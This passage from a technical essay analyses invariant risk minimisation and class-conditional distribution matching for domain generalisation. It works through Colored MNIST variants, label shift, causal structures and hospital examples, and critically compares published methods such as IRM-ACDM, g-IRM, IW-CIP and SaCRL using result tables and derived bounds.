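| Test domain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Test domain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

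When ρ is large, most images in the first domain are green and belong to class 1, and most images in the second are red and belong to class 0. Colour, class and domain all predict one another, a pattern that Guo and colleagues call strong triangle spuriousness.

They calculated that, at ρ = 0.9, the best rule based on colour is right 92.5% of the time in training and 20% in the test domain. A network could also use colour to guess the domain, and the domain to guess the class. In effect, it would put green images in class 1 and all others in class 0, which is right 88.3% of the time in training and 35% in the test domain. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in both.

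Guo and colleagues also changed the training data gradually from the original Colored MNIST to CMNIST+. As they did so, IRM's accuracy fell on both test sets. This supports their view that IRM's early success depended on how similar the two original training domains were.

### Two combined losses

Both of their methods start from Lₛ, the IRMv1 loss for source domain s, which is the risk plus λ times the gradient penalty. IRM-MMD adds the kernel distance between domains within each class:

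Σₛ Lₛ + β Σ_y Σₛ Σₜ≠ₛ MMD²(P(Z | y, s), P(Z | y, t))

IRM-ACDM, short for adversarial conditional distribution matching, adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

Σₛ Lₛ + β Σ_y Σₛ P(s, y) · KL(P(Z | y, s) ‖ P(Z | y))

The sum after β is the conditional mutual information I(Z; E | Y), which a discriminator estimates from the features and the label.

IRM-MMD gives both classes equal weight in every comparison, while IRM-ACDM weights each combination of class and domain in proportion to its size. The few negative examples in the first domain, 5% of the training data, therefore have little influence in IRM-ACDM.

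Guo and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with three input channels for the colours, and matched the features in its second-last layer. For IRM-MMD they used several kernels at once. For IRM-ACDM they updated the discriminator ten times for each encoder update, which should keep the discriminator close to its optimum. They switched on the IRM penalty only after 200 to 1,000 iterations and searched over a wide range of weights for both penalties. They selected models by validation loss on source data alone. Selecting by validation accuracy would have favoured networks that use colour.

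### Results

The accuracies in the test domain, in per cent and averaged over ten runs, were:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| MMD matching alone | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial matching alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| EIIL | 43.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| IRM-MMD | 67.1 | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| IRM-ACDM | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
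| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers its own domains instead of using the recorded ones. At ρ = 0.8, IRM-ACDM beats IRM by 12 points and comes within 3 points of the network given no colour information. It leads IRM by 13 points at 0.85, but the advantage disappears at 0.9.

At ρ = 0.9, IRM, IRM-MMD and IRM-ACDM all score about 49%, close to the 50% that a network ignoring the image would get, since the test domain has balanced classes. A network relying only on colour would be expected to score lower, at 20% or 35%. The higher scores could reflect partial use of shape, as Guo and colleagues suggest for IRM. The penalty could also have driven the outputs towards a constant, as Huh and Baidya observed on the original Colored MNIST, or some runs could have succeeded while others failed badly. Average accuracy doesn't show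 which explanation is right. IRM's score at 0.85 is uncertain in the same way, so part of IRM-ACDM's advantage there may come from easier training rather than a better objective.

### Why matching alone fails

Both forms of matching do about as badly as ERM, although class-conditional matching is supposed to remove spurious features. Guo and colleagues conclude that matching alone cannot solve the problem. They do not say which feature it fails to remove, but readers can work this out from the probabilities in their table.

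In both training domains, a share (1 − ρ)/2 of class 1 images and a share ρ of class 0 images are red. At ρ = 0.9, these shares are 5% and 90%. A feature that records only whether an image is red therefore has the same distribution within each class in both domains, so no class-conditional penalty, however large its weight, can penalise it.

Colour also predicts the class well in training. The rule "class 0 if red, otherwise class 1" is right 94.5% of the time in the first domain and 90.5% in the second, for an average of 92.5%, which is the best any rule based on colour can reach. In the test domain, 80% of class 1 and only 20% of class 0 is red, so the rule is right 20% of the time.

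Matching still has an effect, but not a helpful one. Within class 1, most images are green in the first domain and blue in the second, so a network that distinguishes the two colours incurs a penalty. It can avoid this by treating green and blue alike. At ρ = 0.9, that raises the lowest cross-entropy loss achievable from colour by a small amount, from 0.247 to 0.263, and does not reduce accuracy. The training objective adds the risks of the two source domains, so the total increase is about 0.031. The adversarial penalty on the full colour information is 0.096, so treating the colours alike lowers the objective once the weight β exceeds about 0.32. Matching thus removes colour information that has little effect on the source risks and leaves the part that fails in the test domain.

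The failure depends on how the dataset was built. If red had been more common within class 0 in one source domain than in the other, the matching penalty would have penalised redness as well. The results therefore show that matching alone can fail, but not that it usually does.

### What label shift exposes

Redness satisfies conditional invariance but not predictive invariance. Class 1 makes up 90% of the images in the first domain and only 10% in the second, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a red image is in class 1 differs between the two. At ρ = 0.9, Guo and colleagues calculate that this probability is 33.3% in the first domain and 0.6% in the second. For images that are not red, the probabilities are 98.8% and 51.4%. An IRM term can therefore penalise the use of redness, while a matching term cannot.

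The same reasoning applies to shape. Guo and colleagues state that P(Y | shape) is the same in every domain, as IRM requires, but their table contradicts this. If 75% of the digits 0 to 4 and 25% of the digits 5 to 9 belonged to class 1 in every domain, the share of class 1 would always lie between 25% and 75%, whatever the mix of digits, so shares of 90% and 10% would be impossible.

The procedure in the paper's appendix explains the contradiction. Guo and colleagues first flip 25% of the labels and then assign images to the training domains according to the flipped labels. This leaves the mix of shapes within each class unchanged, so it holds P(shape | Y) constant across domains instead of P(Y | shape). A digit from 0 to 4 has a 96.4% chance of being in class 1 in the first domain but a 25% chance in the second. Shape therefore satisfies conditional invariance and violates predictive invariance,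 as redness does.

An earlier version of the paper reverses the two steps, assigning images to domains by their true digit class and then flipping the labels. This would keep P(Y | shape) fixed, as the authors intended, but the shares of class 1 would be 70% and 30%, not 90% and 10%. Shape would also violate conditional invariance, because the digits 0 to 4 would make up 96.4% of class 1 in one domain and 25% in the other. The matching penalty would therefore discourage the network from using shape.

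That version also reports lower accuracies for IRM-ACDM of 57.2%, 44.8% and 42.9% at the three values of ρ, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points. The improvement in the later version would be expected if matching no longer penalised the use of shape, but it does not prove this, since Guo and colleagues also widened their search over settings. The EIIL figures are identical in the two versions, which suggests that they did not rerun it, so EIIL and the other methods may not have been compared on the same data.

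With the later recipe, no representation satisfies both conditions. Shape and redness each violate predictive invariance. A constant representation also violates it, because P(Y) differs between the sources. So if the combined method works, it is because the penalties are soft and the practical IRM penalty is weaker than the full condition.

### How the two penalties interact

A network that uses only shape and fits the pooled training data gives digits 0 to 4 a 75% probability of being in class 1 and digits 5 to 9 a 25% probability. The true values in the first domain are 96.4% and 75%, so both predictions are too low. Raising the first would require more extreme outputs and raising the second less extreme ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. The same happens in reverse in the second domain. IRMv1 detects only errors that a common rescaling of the outputs would reduce, so its penalty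 for this network is zero, even though the relation between shape and label changes greatly between domains.

The following values compare this network with several that use colour, and are calculated from the published probabilities for ρ = 0.9. The IRMv1 penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives over the two training domains, before multiplying by λ.

| What the network uses | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Same distribution within classes? | IRMv1 penalty |
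|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three colours | 0.247 | 92.5% | 20% | No | 0.0005 |
| Redness, fitted to the pooled data | 0.263 | 92.5% | 20% | Yes | 0.0057 |
| Redness, with altered confidence | 0.364 | 92.5% | 20% | Yes | 0 |
| Shape | 0.562 | 75% | 75% | Yes | 0 |

The first two rows suggest why the combination does better than either penalty alone. With all three colours, the errors on green and red images nearly cancel, so the IRMv1 penalty is small. Its weight λ would have to exceed about 1,160 before shape had the lower total loss. Matching merges green with blue, so the errors no longer nearly cancel and the IRMv1 penalty is about ten times as large. A weight of about 105 is then enough to give shape a lower total loss than redness fitted in the ordinary way.

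The third row shows how fragile this is. A network that uses only redness can give images that are not red a 66.7% probability of being in class 1, and red images a 1.2% probability. Its errors then cancel in both domains, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. It also satisfies conditional invariance and has a much lower training loss than a network that uses shape, so its combined loss is lower however large λ and β are. The same is true at ρ = 0.8, where the corresponding network has a training loss of 0.435.

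This is a non-invariant predictor that neither the risk nor the penalty in IRM would discard. Arjovsky and colleagues had asked whether such predictors exist. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features.

The 70% accuracy at ρ = 0.8 is therefore probably due in part to the path that training took. The network may have reached a solution based on shape before it found the right confidence levels for redness. This should happen less often as ρ rises, because the advantage of ordinary redness over shape in training loss grows from 0.14 at ρ = 0.8 to 0.30 at ρ = 0.9. That is consistent with the gain disappearing, but only inspecting the trained networks could confirm it.

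### Balancing the classes instead

If label shift makes the two conditions conflict, one alternative is to remove the shift and use IRM alone. Wang and Veitch took this approach for anti-causal tasks, in which the label causes the features. They showed that changing P(Y) between domains is enough to make IRM fail on a simplified Colored MNIST. Their remedy, generalised IRM (g-IRM), weights each example's loss by P₀(Y)/Pₛ(Y), where Pₛ is the class distribution in domain s and P₀ is a reference distribution shared by all domains. Examples therefore get more weight if their class is rarer in their domain than in the reference distribution.

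Under Wang and Veitch's causal assumptions, an anti-causal representation that satisfies conditional invariance also satisfies g-IRM for any choice of P₀. They note that people who use IRM often balance the classes without documenting it. They argue that balancing is a substantive choice because it changes which relation is assumed to stay stable, from P(Y|Z) to P(Z|Y).

Guo and colleagues tried the same thing on CMNIST+ by oversampling the smaller class in each domain, and it did not improve IRM. As the table of probabilities shows, balancing restores the stable relation between shape and label, but it also makes the relation between redness and label stable. After balancing at ρ = 0.9, a red image has a 5.3% chance of being in class 1 in both source domains, and any other image has a 90.5% chance. Redness then satisfies marginal, conditional and predictive invariance across the sources,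 and it predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even an exact solution of IRM would keep it.

Balancing thus removes an invalid reason for rejecting shape, but it also removes the only evidence in the source data against redness. Without balancing, label shift provides that evidence, but an exact IRM constraint would rule out shape for the same reason.

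## When class-conditional matching supports prediction in a new domain

The matching penalty compares the sources only with one another, so redness in Colored MNIST plus incurs no penalty but is still misleading in the test domain. Any guarantee for the target must therefore assume that P(Z|Y) is the same there as in the sources. If this assumption holds, the guarantee is simple and fairly strong.

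### Each class keeps its error rate

Let e_y be the share of class y that the classifier h gets wrong. Since h receives only Z, this share depends only on the distribution of Z within the class, and so it has the same value in the target as in the sources. If class y makes up a share π_y of the target, the target error is

Σ_y π_y e_y ≤ max_y e_y

The left side is a weighted average of the class error rates, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose h misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 4% of healthy ones. Its error is 7% at a hospital where half the patients are sick, 8.8% where 80% are sick, and at most 10% anywhere.

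Wang and Veitch show that, for a general loss, the target risk equals the source risk after weighting each example by the ratio of its class's share in the target to its share in the source. When the share of sick patients rises from 50% to 80%, the largest ratio is 1.6, so the risk can grow by at most 60%. They argue that class proportions often change only moderately in practice, in which case a classifier trained on an invariant representation stays close to optimal.

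The premise will rarely hold exactly. Suppose that, for each class, the distributions of Z in the source and the target differ by at most δ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and a mistake on class y is an event defined by Z, so each class's error rate changes by at most δ. With fixed class weights, their weighted average also changes by at most δ. With δ = 0.03, the classifier in the example has an error of at most 11.8% at the hospital with 80% sick patients. The bound does not apply to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes on a small part of the target can make it arbitrarily large.

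Total variation can be large even when two domains barely differ in ways that affect a classifier. If a feature takes the values 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on at one hospital and 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on at another, the total variation is 1, the maximum, although a classifier with a single threshold would treat the two hospitals almost identically. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder distance that counts only differences in the decisions of the classifiers under consideration. The argument for δ also works with this distance.

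Under the guarantee, error rates stay the same in the new domain, but they can still be high. For example, a constant representation satisfies the premise perfectly, yet the classifier on top of it misclassifies every example of at least one class.

### What a change in class proportions still costs

As in the class-resampled Colored MNIST, a classifier can keep its error rates (25% in each class) and still do worse than always predicting the commoner class. A score with three levels shows what goes wrong and how to repair it. Suppose the score has the same distribution within each class at every hospital:

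| Score | Share of sick patients | Share of healthy patients | Risk if 50% are sick | Risk if 80% are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 17% | 44% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 43% | 75% |
| High | 60% | 10% | 86% | 96% |

A classifier is trained on data in which half of the patients are sick. It flags only patients with a high score and is right 75% of the time. At a hospital where 80% of patients are sick, its accuracy falls to 66%. A patient with a medium score is probably sick there, so flagging these patients too raises accuracy to 82%.

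The prior correction makes this adjustment without retraining:

P_target(y|z) ∝ P_source(y|z) · P_target(y) / P_source(y)

The correction multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share in the new domain divided by its share in the source domain, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With two classes, this adds a constant to the log-odds. For example, if the share of the sick class rises from 50% to 80%, the odds of being sick are multiplied by 4, so the log-odds increase by log 4, or about 1.39. If the classifier was trained on several pooled sources, the denominator is the class's share in the pool. The formula is Bayes' rule under conditional invariance, so correcting the class shares alone does not give the right probabilities if P(Z|Y) also changes.

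The correction needs the class proportions of the target, which source data cannot supply because the premise allows them to take any value. They may come from outside, for instance from a survey of how common the disease is. Otherwise, unlabelled target inputs are enough. If the classifier flags a share t of sick patients, a share f of healthy ones and a share q of all patients at the new hospital, then q = πt + (1 − π)f, and the share of sick patients is

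π = (q − f) / (t − f)

The original classifier has t = 0.6 and f = 0.1. If it flags half of the new patients (q = 0.5), then π = (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. This estimate is more sensitive to errors in q when the classifier is weak. If t and f differ by only 5 percentage points, an error of one percentage point in q shifts π by 20 points.

Without target inputs, one can choose the decision threshold that minimises the larger of the class error rates. This gives the best protection against unknown class proportions, but it lowers accuracy when the target domain has the same proportions as the sources.

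### Causes and effects of the label

Whether the premise is plausible depends largely on how the data arise. For example, smoking is a cause of lung disease, while a visible lesion on a scan is an effect of it. Suppose that at both hospital A and hospital B, 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers are sick, but 20% of patients smoke at A and 60% at B. In a separate data set, suppose that 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients have a lesion at both hospitals, but 10% of patients are sick at A and 40% at B.

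| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smokers who are sick | 20% | 20% |
| Share of sick patients who smoke | 50% | 86% |
| Share of patients with a lesion who are sick | 47% | 84% |
| Share of sick patients with a lesion | 80% | 80% |

Smoking satisfies predictive invariance and violates conditional invariance, and the lesion does the opposite. A class-conditional penalty would therefore discourage a network from using smoking, even though it is a good predictor at both hospitals.

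Wang and Veitch turn this contrast into a theorem. They start from nuisance factors, such as room lighting, which affect the input but not the label. A hidden variable influences both the nuisance factors and the label, and its distribution is the only thing that differs between domains. Their ideal representation would stay the same if someone changed the nuisance factors and nothing else, for example by switching off the light before taking the same photograph. They prove that only three families of causal structure fit these assumptions, and they derive a condition that the ideal representation satisfies in each:

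| Causal structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the useful features | Eye disease damages blood vessels visible in a photograph | Conditional invariance |
| Confounded descendant: the useful features cause the label, and the input also contains other features | Disease status from many medical tests, some of which reflect causes and others effects | Predictive invariance |
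| Confounded outcome: a hidden variable affects the label directly but not the useful features | Whether readers find a review helpful, when their mood varies between types of product | Marginal invariance |

In the anti-causal case, some clinics have more sick patients than others, but the clinic can influence the blood vessels only through the disease. Given the diagnosis, the clinic therefore adds no information about the vessels, which is conditional invariance. The confounded-outcome case is the least favourable for prediction. Even a representation free of all nuisance factors may relate to the label differently in every domain, so Wang and Veitch can offer no guarantee without further assumptions.

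The theorem shows that in an anti-causal task, requiring conditional invariance does not exclude the ideal representation, while requiring the wrong condition may. However, a representation can satisfy conditional invariance without being ideal, as redness does in Colored MNIST plus.

Wang and Veitch tested the effect of choosing the wrong condition on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST with four training domains. The shape bit agreed with the label 75% of the time. The colour bit agreed 80% to 95% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain, and the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90% across the training domains. When the label generated the shape, IRMv1 predicted the positive class only if both bits were positive, which gives a test accuracy of 42.5%. Their class-balanced version, g-IRM, effectively ignored colour and reached 75%. When the shape generated the label instead,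 IRMv1 reached 75% and g-IRM output zero for every input. Wang and Veitch avoided the noise levels at which IRMv1 fails for unrelated reasons, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but the problem has only four possible inputs.

People who know the nuisance factors can sometimes avoid the choice by varying those factors artificially. Wang and Veitch prove that if the training data include every possible variation of each input, and the encoder must give them all the same representation, training produces the best invariant predictor under any of the three structures. Real augmentation falls short of this because nobody can list every variation, and some changes alter the label, as when recolouring a bird turns it into another species. Changing the brightness of retinal photographs is safer and may help even if it deals with only one nuisance factor.

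Zhang and colleagues justify C-DANN in a similar way in their causal account of domain generalisation. They divide the hidden causes of an image into core factors, which matter for the label, and non-core factors, such as the background. In their model for C-DANN, the domain affects the class proportions, and the label produces the core factors by the same process in every domain. They prove that an encoder which depends only on the core factors satisfies conditional invariance, and that the prior-normalised mixtures also match across domains. These results give a reason for both kinds of domain classifier in C-DANN. Their corresponding result for marginal matching requires the core factors to have the same distribution in every domain.

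They caution that in the C-DANN model, P(Y | core factors) can change between domains, and then no classifier fitted to the sources is optimal for the target. Under their assumptions, this change comes entirely from the class proportions, so the prior correction would remove it if we knew the target's proportions.

Even in an anti-causal task, the label has to produce the useful features in the same way in every domain for class-conditional matching to support prediction. For example, if patients at a new clinic seek help later, their disease is more advanced, so the blood vessels of sick patients look different there even though the disease still causes the damage.

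### Conditionally invariant components

Wu and colleagues study what can be achieved when such features exist and unlabelled target inputs are available. They call features conditionally invariant components if their distribution given the label is the same in every source and in the target. Standard methods for label shift assume this of the entire input, which would not hold for images from a new camera. Wu and colleagues assume it only of a representation, which they look for by matching the source domains class by class.

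The importance-weighted conditional invariant penalty (IW-CIP) method has three steps. It first trains an encoder and a classifier with ordinary class-conditional matching. It then estimates how much more or less common each class is in the target than in each source. Finally, it trains a new encoder and classifier with the same matching penalty, but weights the source examples so that their class proportions approximate the target's.

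The middle step extends the earlier calculation of π to any number of classes. For each source, one solves

μ = C w

where μᵢ is the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class i, and Cᵢⱼ is the share of source examples that it assigns to class i and that belong to class j. The solution wⱼ is the ratio of class j's share in the target to its share in the source. For the three-level score, with half of the source patients sick and half of the target patients flagged, the equations are

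0.30 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.5
0.20 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.5

and the solution is w₁ = 1.6 for sick patients and w₀ = 0.4 for healthy ones. These weights turn a source with 50% sick patients into one with 80%.

Wu and colleagues retrain the encoder in the last step, even though the first encoder already satisfies the matching condition, because retraining simplifies their proof and often improved accuracy in their experiments. The best features can also depend on the class proportions. When nearly everyone is sick, for example, features that identify the few healthy patients are more useful.

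Their first bound applies to any classifier h on a representation Z:

target error ≤ weighted source error + error in the weights + Ψ

The weighted source error is an average over the sources. The error in the weights is the largest error for any class, also averaged over the sources. Ψ is the largest distance, across all classes and sources, between the source and target distributions of Z within a class, using the milder distance described above. If the weights are exact, the bound reduces to the argument for δ.

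The term for the weights is quite loose. If a weight is off by 0.1, the bound rises by 10 percentage points. But the weights multiply only the examples that h gets wrong, so the weighted error can change by at most a tenth of the ordinary source error. For a classifier with 10% error, the change is at most one percentage point.

A second bound compares the trained classifier with the best classifier that uses only conditionally invariant components. The difference is at most Ψ plus twice the error in the weights, plus the matching penalty of the best classifier's representation on the finite source samples, plus two terms for limited data that shrink as the source samples grow.

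More data cannot remove Ψ, the deviation from conditional invariance, and measuring it would require target labels. Ψ enters the calculation twice, because it also increases the error in the estimated weights. The equations for those weights assume that the classifier makes the same mistakes in the target as in the source. To control Ψ, Wu and colleagues assume an anti-causal model in which the label determines the average input and the remaining noise has the same distribution in every domain. They also argue that features that match across varied sources will probably match in the target, which is reasonable but not guaranteed.

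The best conditionally invariant classifier may also be less accurate on the target than the best classifier for that target. Matching across many sources discards every feature that varies in any of them, including some that would have been useful. Wu and colleagues note that such methods are therefore often not the most accurate, even when their target error is close to their source error.

Methods that match P(Z) between one source and the unlabelled target discard less information, but they can learn a label-flipping feature, defined by Wu and colleagues as one whose correlation with some class has opposite signs in the source and the target. Colour in Colored MNIST is such a feature, and matching P(Z) does not exclude it because its marginal distribution is the same in both domains. Class-conditional matching can exclude a label-flipping feature if the feature's relation to the label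 differs between the sources.

Conditionally invariant components can help to detect such a failure without target labels. Suppose a conditionally invariant classifier is wrong for at most 10% of target patients, and another classifier disagrees with it on 40% of them. The second classifier must be wrong for at least 30%, because the first classifier's errors explain at most 10 points of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues derive lower bounds on target error from conditionally invariant components. They also propose JointDIP, which adds these components to marginal matching, and prove that it makes label flipping less likely under structural equation models. Both the bounds and JointDIP depend on finding components that are conditionally invariant in the target.

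### Choosing the condition from the data

The causal structure is often unclear, and one data set may mix causes of a disease with its symptoms. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proposes SaCRL, a method that selects one of the three conditions during training. It measures how strongly the representation violates conditional, predictive and marginal invariance (V₁, V₂ and V₃) using the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, a kernel statistic that is zero only if two variables are independent. For the two conditions that involve conditioning, SaCRL applies this criterion to the residuals of kernel regressions.

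The penalty is a soft minimum of the three violations:

−(1/β) log(exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃))

At small β, all three violations influence training. As β grows, the penalty approaches the smallest of them. SaCRL raises β gradually to avoid settling on one condition while the estimates are still noisy, and at the end it selects the condition with the smallest violation. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one reduces accuracy. Behnam and Wang prove that, given enough data, the selection is correct with high probability if one of the three structures is true, the domains vary enough, and the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal structure implies.

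On synthetic data with three domains, SaCRL chose the intended structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples and at least 95% with 5,000. On five problems built from published Bayesian networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. None of those five was anti-causal, so the evidence that SaCRL can recognise anti-causal problems, which suit class-conditional matching, comes from the synthetic data. In that data, the classes were equally common in every domain and only the amount of noise in the features changed. The spread of every linear feature within each class therefore differed between domains, which violates conditional invariance. SaCRL evidently measured a smaller violation for the anti-causal structure than for the others, which is a weaker result than finding an invariant representation.

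The number of domains matters too. On synthetic confounded-descendant data with 2,000 examples, SaCRL was right in 71.5% of runs with two domains, 89.0% with three and 96.5% with four. Colored MNIST, where Behnam and Wang tested it next, has two training domains. The test accuracies, with standard deviations over five runs, were:

| Method | What it enforces | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
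| IRM | Predictive invariance | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| V-REx | Equal risk in every domain | 24.3% ± 12.8 |
| CIRCE | Conditional invariance | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | The condition it selects | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

SaCRL has the best score, 45.2%, but guessing would give 50% with two balanced classes, so it still uses colour. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, which someone facing a new domain could not do.

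CIRCE's score is almost exactly the 10% that a network relying only on colour would get, which suggests that its penalty had almost no effect. A rough calculation for the original Colored MNIST supports this. With a kernel between 0 and 1, the two-domain form of CIRCE given earlier yields a penalty of at most about 0.0006 for any use of colour, while dropping colour raises the best cross-entropy by 0.21. The penalty's weight would therefore have to exceed about 300 for dropping colour to reduce the total loss. Behnam and Wang report trying weights from 0.5 to 5. If CIRCE's weight was in that range, its score is little evidence for or against conditional invariance as a goal.

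They regard Colored MNIST as anti-causal and attribute IRM's low score to enforcing the condition for the wrong causal structure. The experiment does not support this. With balanced classes, digit shape satisfies both conditions, and Wang and Veitch point out that either causal direction between shape and label can then explain the data. Behnam and Wang's proof that predictive invariance fails in anti-causal tasks requires the domain to influence the class proportions, which it does not do here. IRM also scored only 6 points below ERM, and the standard error of that difference is about 8. CIRCE, which enforces the condition they consider correct, did worse than IRM.

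A further problem is that SaCRL's penalty does little to discourage a network from using colour. The penalty approaches the smallest of three violations, and colour alone satisfies marginal invariance here. SaCRL reportedly selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, but all three violations are zero for a representation of shape, so they cannot identify the structure. SaCRL's advantage over ERM may come from other parts of the method, such as its emphasis on the worse-performing domains.

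On PACS, Behnam and Wang trained on three image styles at a time and tested on the fourth, with a frozen pre-trained network supplying the features:

| Held-out style | Selected condition | ERM | IRM | CIRCE | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Predictive | 93.2% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Art painting | Conditional | 66.0% | 66.2% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Cartoon | Predictive | 51.8% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 54.0% |
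| Sketch | Conditional | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.3% | 40.5% |

A permutation test rejected even the best-fitting condition in every row, with p-values from 0.008 to 0.037, so Behnam and Wang describe each selection as the closest of the three structures, not as an identified one. They take the variation between rows as a sign that SaCRL responds to the data. It does, but the selection probably reflects which style differences are easiest to detect, since the relation between an object's class and its picture presumably does not reverse when cartoons replace sketches in the training set.

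SaCRL beat ERM by 0.8 to 2.9 points on these four targets. Selecting the right condition does not readily explain the gain, because CIRCE did slightly worse than ERM even on the two targets where SaCRL selected conditional invariance. SaCRL had no advantage when photographs were held out and the whole network was trained, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

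## When the useful features themselves vary within a class

Class-conditional matching penalises every feature whose distribution within a class differs between the sources. This can include the features that predict best, which matching can then discard or distort. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma argue in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that conditional invariance is not enough for generalisation. They give the examples of handwriting, where the shape of the same digit differs between groups of people, and medical images, which vary with the patients' build.

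### How matching removes a useful feature

Let S be 1 for patients who carry a certain gene variant and 0 for everyone else. At two hospitals, 75% of carriers and 25% of non-carriers are sick, so predicting the disease from S is right 75% of the time at both. The hospitals differ only in how many of their patients are carriers. The other shares follow from Bayes' rule, and they are the same as in the version of Colored MNIST with a changed mix of digits:

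| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are carriers | 50% | 80% |
| Share of patients who are sick | 50% | 65% |
| Share of sick patients who are carriers | 75% | 92.3% |
| Share of healthy patients who are carriers | 25% | 57.1% |

Suppose an encoder computes Z from S alone, possibly with added randomness. For any event defined by Z, let a₁ be its probability for carriers and a₀ its probability for non-carriers. Among sick patients, the event has probability 0.75a₁ + 0.25a₀ at hospital A and 0.923a₁ + 0.077a₀ at hospital B. The difference is 0.173(a₁ − a₀), so conditional invariance requires a₁ = a₀. This holds for every event, so Z is independent of S. Since Z depends on the patient only through S, it contains no information about the disease either. The best remaining rule is to predict the more common class, which is right 50% of the time at A and 65% at B.

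In practice the penalty is soft, but it doesn't have to be very strong to have this effect. With hospitals of equal size, the conditional mutual information between S and the hospital is 0.039, and dropping S raises the best average cross-entropy from 0.562 to 0.682. Under an adversarial penalty, the useless representation therefore has a lower total loss than S once the penalty's weight exceeds about 3. Removing colour from the original Colored MNIST took a weight of about 21 with the same kind of penalty, and a weight that large would also remove S.

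If the encoder can recognise the hospital, it can also use a different rule at each one. Suppose that at A it sets Z = 1 for all carriers and a random 36% of non-carriers, while at B it does so for 91% of carriers and no non-carriers. Then 84% of sick patients and 52% of healthy patients have Z = 1 at both hospitals, so the match is exact. Predicting disease from Z is right 66% of the time at A and 71% at B. However, neither rule is likely to suit a third hospital with a different share of carriers.

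S satisfies predictive invariance, so an exact solution of IRM could keep it. But *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of shift, which it calls invariant covariate shift, also causes problems for methods that aim at predictive invariance. The paper finds that IRM needs more data to cope with the shift. V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between domains, can choose the wrong features even with unlimited data.

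V-REx may penalise the best predictor, because that predictor's risk can differ between domains. In the earlier example, low, medium and high severity scores mean a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of disease. The best predictor is wrong for half of the patients with medium scores and a quarter of the others. Its error rate is therefore 45% at a hospital where 80% of scores are medium, and 30% at one where 20% are.

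Wong and colleagues instead compare weighted risks. One version weights each patient by how common that patient's score is at the other hospital. Low, medium and high scores then contribute in the ratio 1:4:1 at both hospitals, and the weighted errors agree. For a linear regression model with enough sufficiently varied domains, they prove that a predictor with equal weighted risks must ignore all spurious features. Because the weights depend on the useful features, which are unknown at the start, their algorithm has to estimate the weights and features together.

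### A matched representation that fails in the target

Mahajan and colleagues constructed an example in which matching selects a misleading feature over a perfect one. The label is 1 whenever a useful feature x_c is at least zero. The network does not observe x_c directly. It receives x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α, where α is an offset that depends on the domain, as a scanner's brightness might. Within each class, the values are spread evenly over these ranges:

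| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset α | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x_c in class 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x_c in class 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁ in class 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ in class 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

The feature x₁ satisfies conditional invariance across the sources, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly there. In the target, only a quarter of class 1 lies above the threshold, so overall accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers x_c and gives 100% accuracy in all three domains, but it violates conditional invariance, so the penalty favours x₁.

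The example works only because x_c falls by 1 between the sources while the offset rises by 1. Real shifts will rarely cancel exactly, but a flexible encoder that can recognise the domain may produce the cancellation itself, as in the hospital example.

Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, describe a similar problem as over-matching. They bound the target error, averaged over classes, by

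average source error + κ + αε

Here κ is the largest remaining mismatch between sources within a class, and ε is the within-class distance from the target's raw inputs to the nearest source. The coefficient α, which is unrelated to the offset above, measures how much the distribution of Z can change with the input. For a deterministic encoder, α is 1 unless the output is constant. When α is 1, the bound allows all of the shift ε to become error, however well the sources match.

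Mahajan and colleagues also state that if P(x_c|Y) is the same in every domain and the labels have no noise, class-conditional matching gives a representation Z that contains no information about the domain beyond what is in x_c. Their proof misses the case where Z and x_c each contain no information about the domain within a class but are informative about it together.

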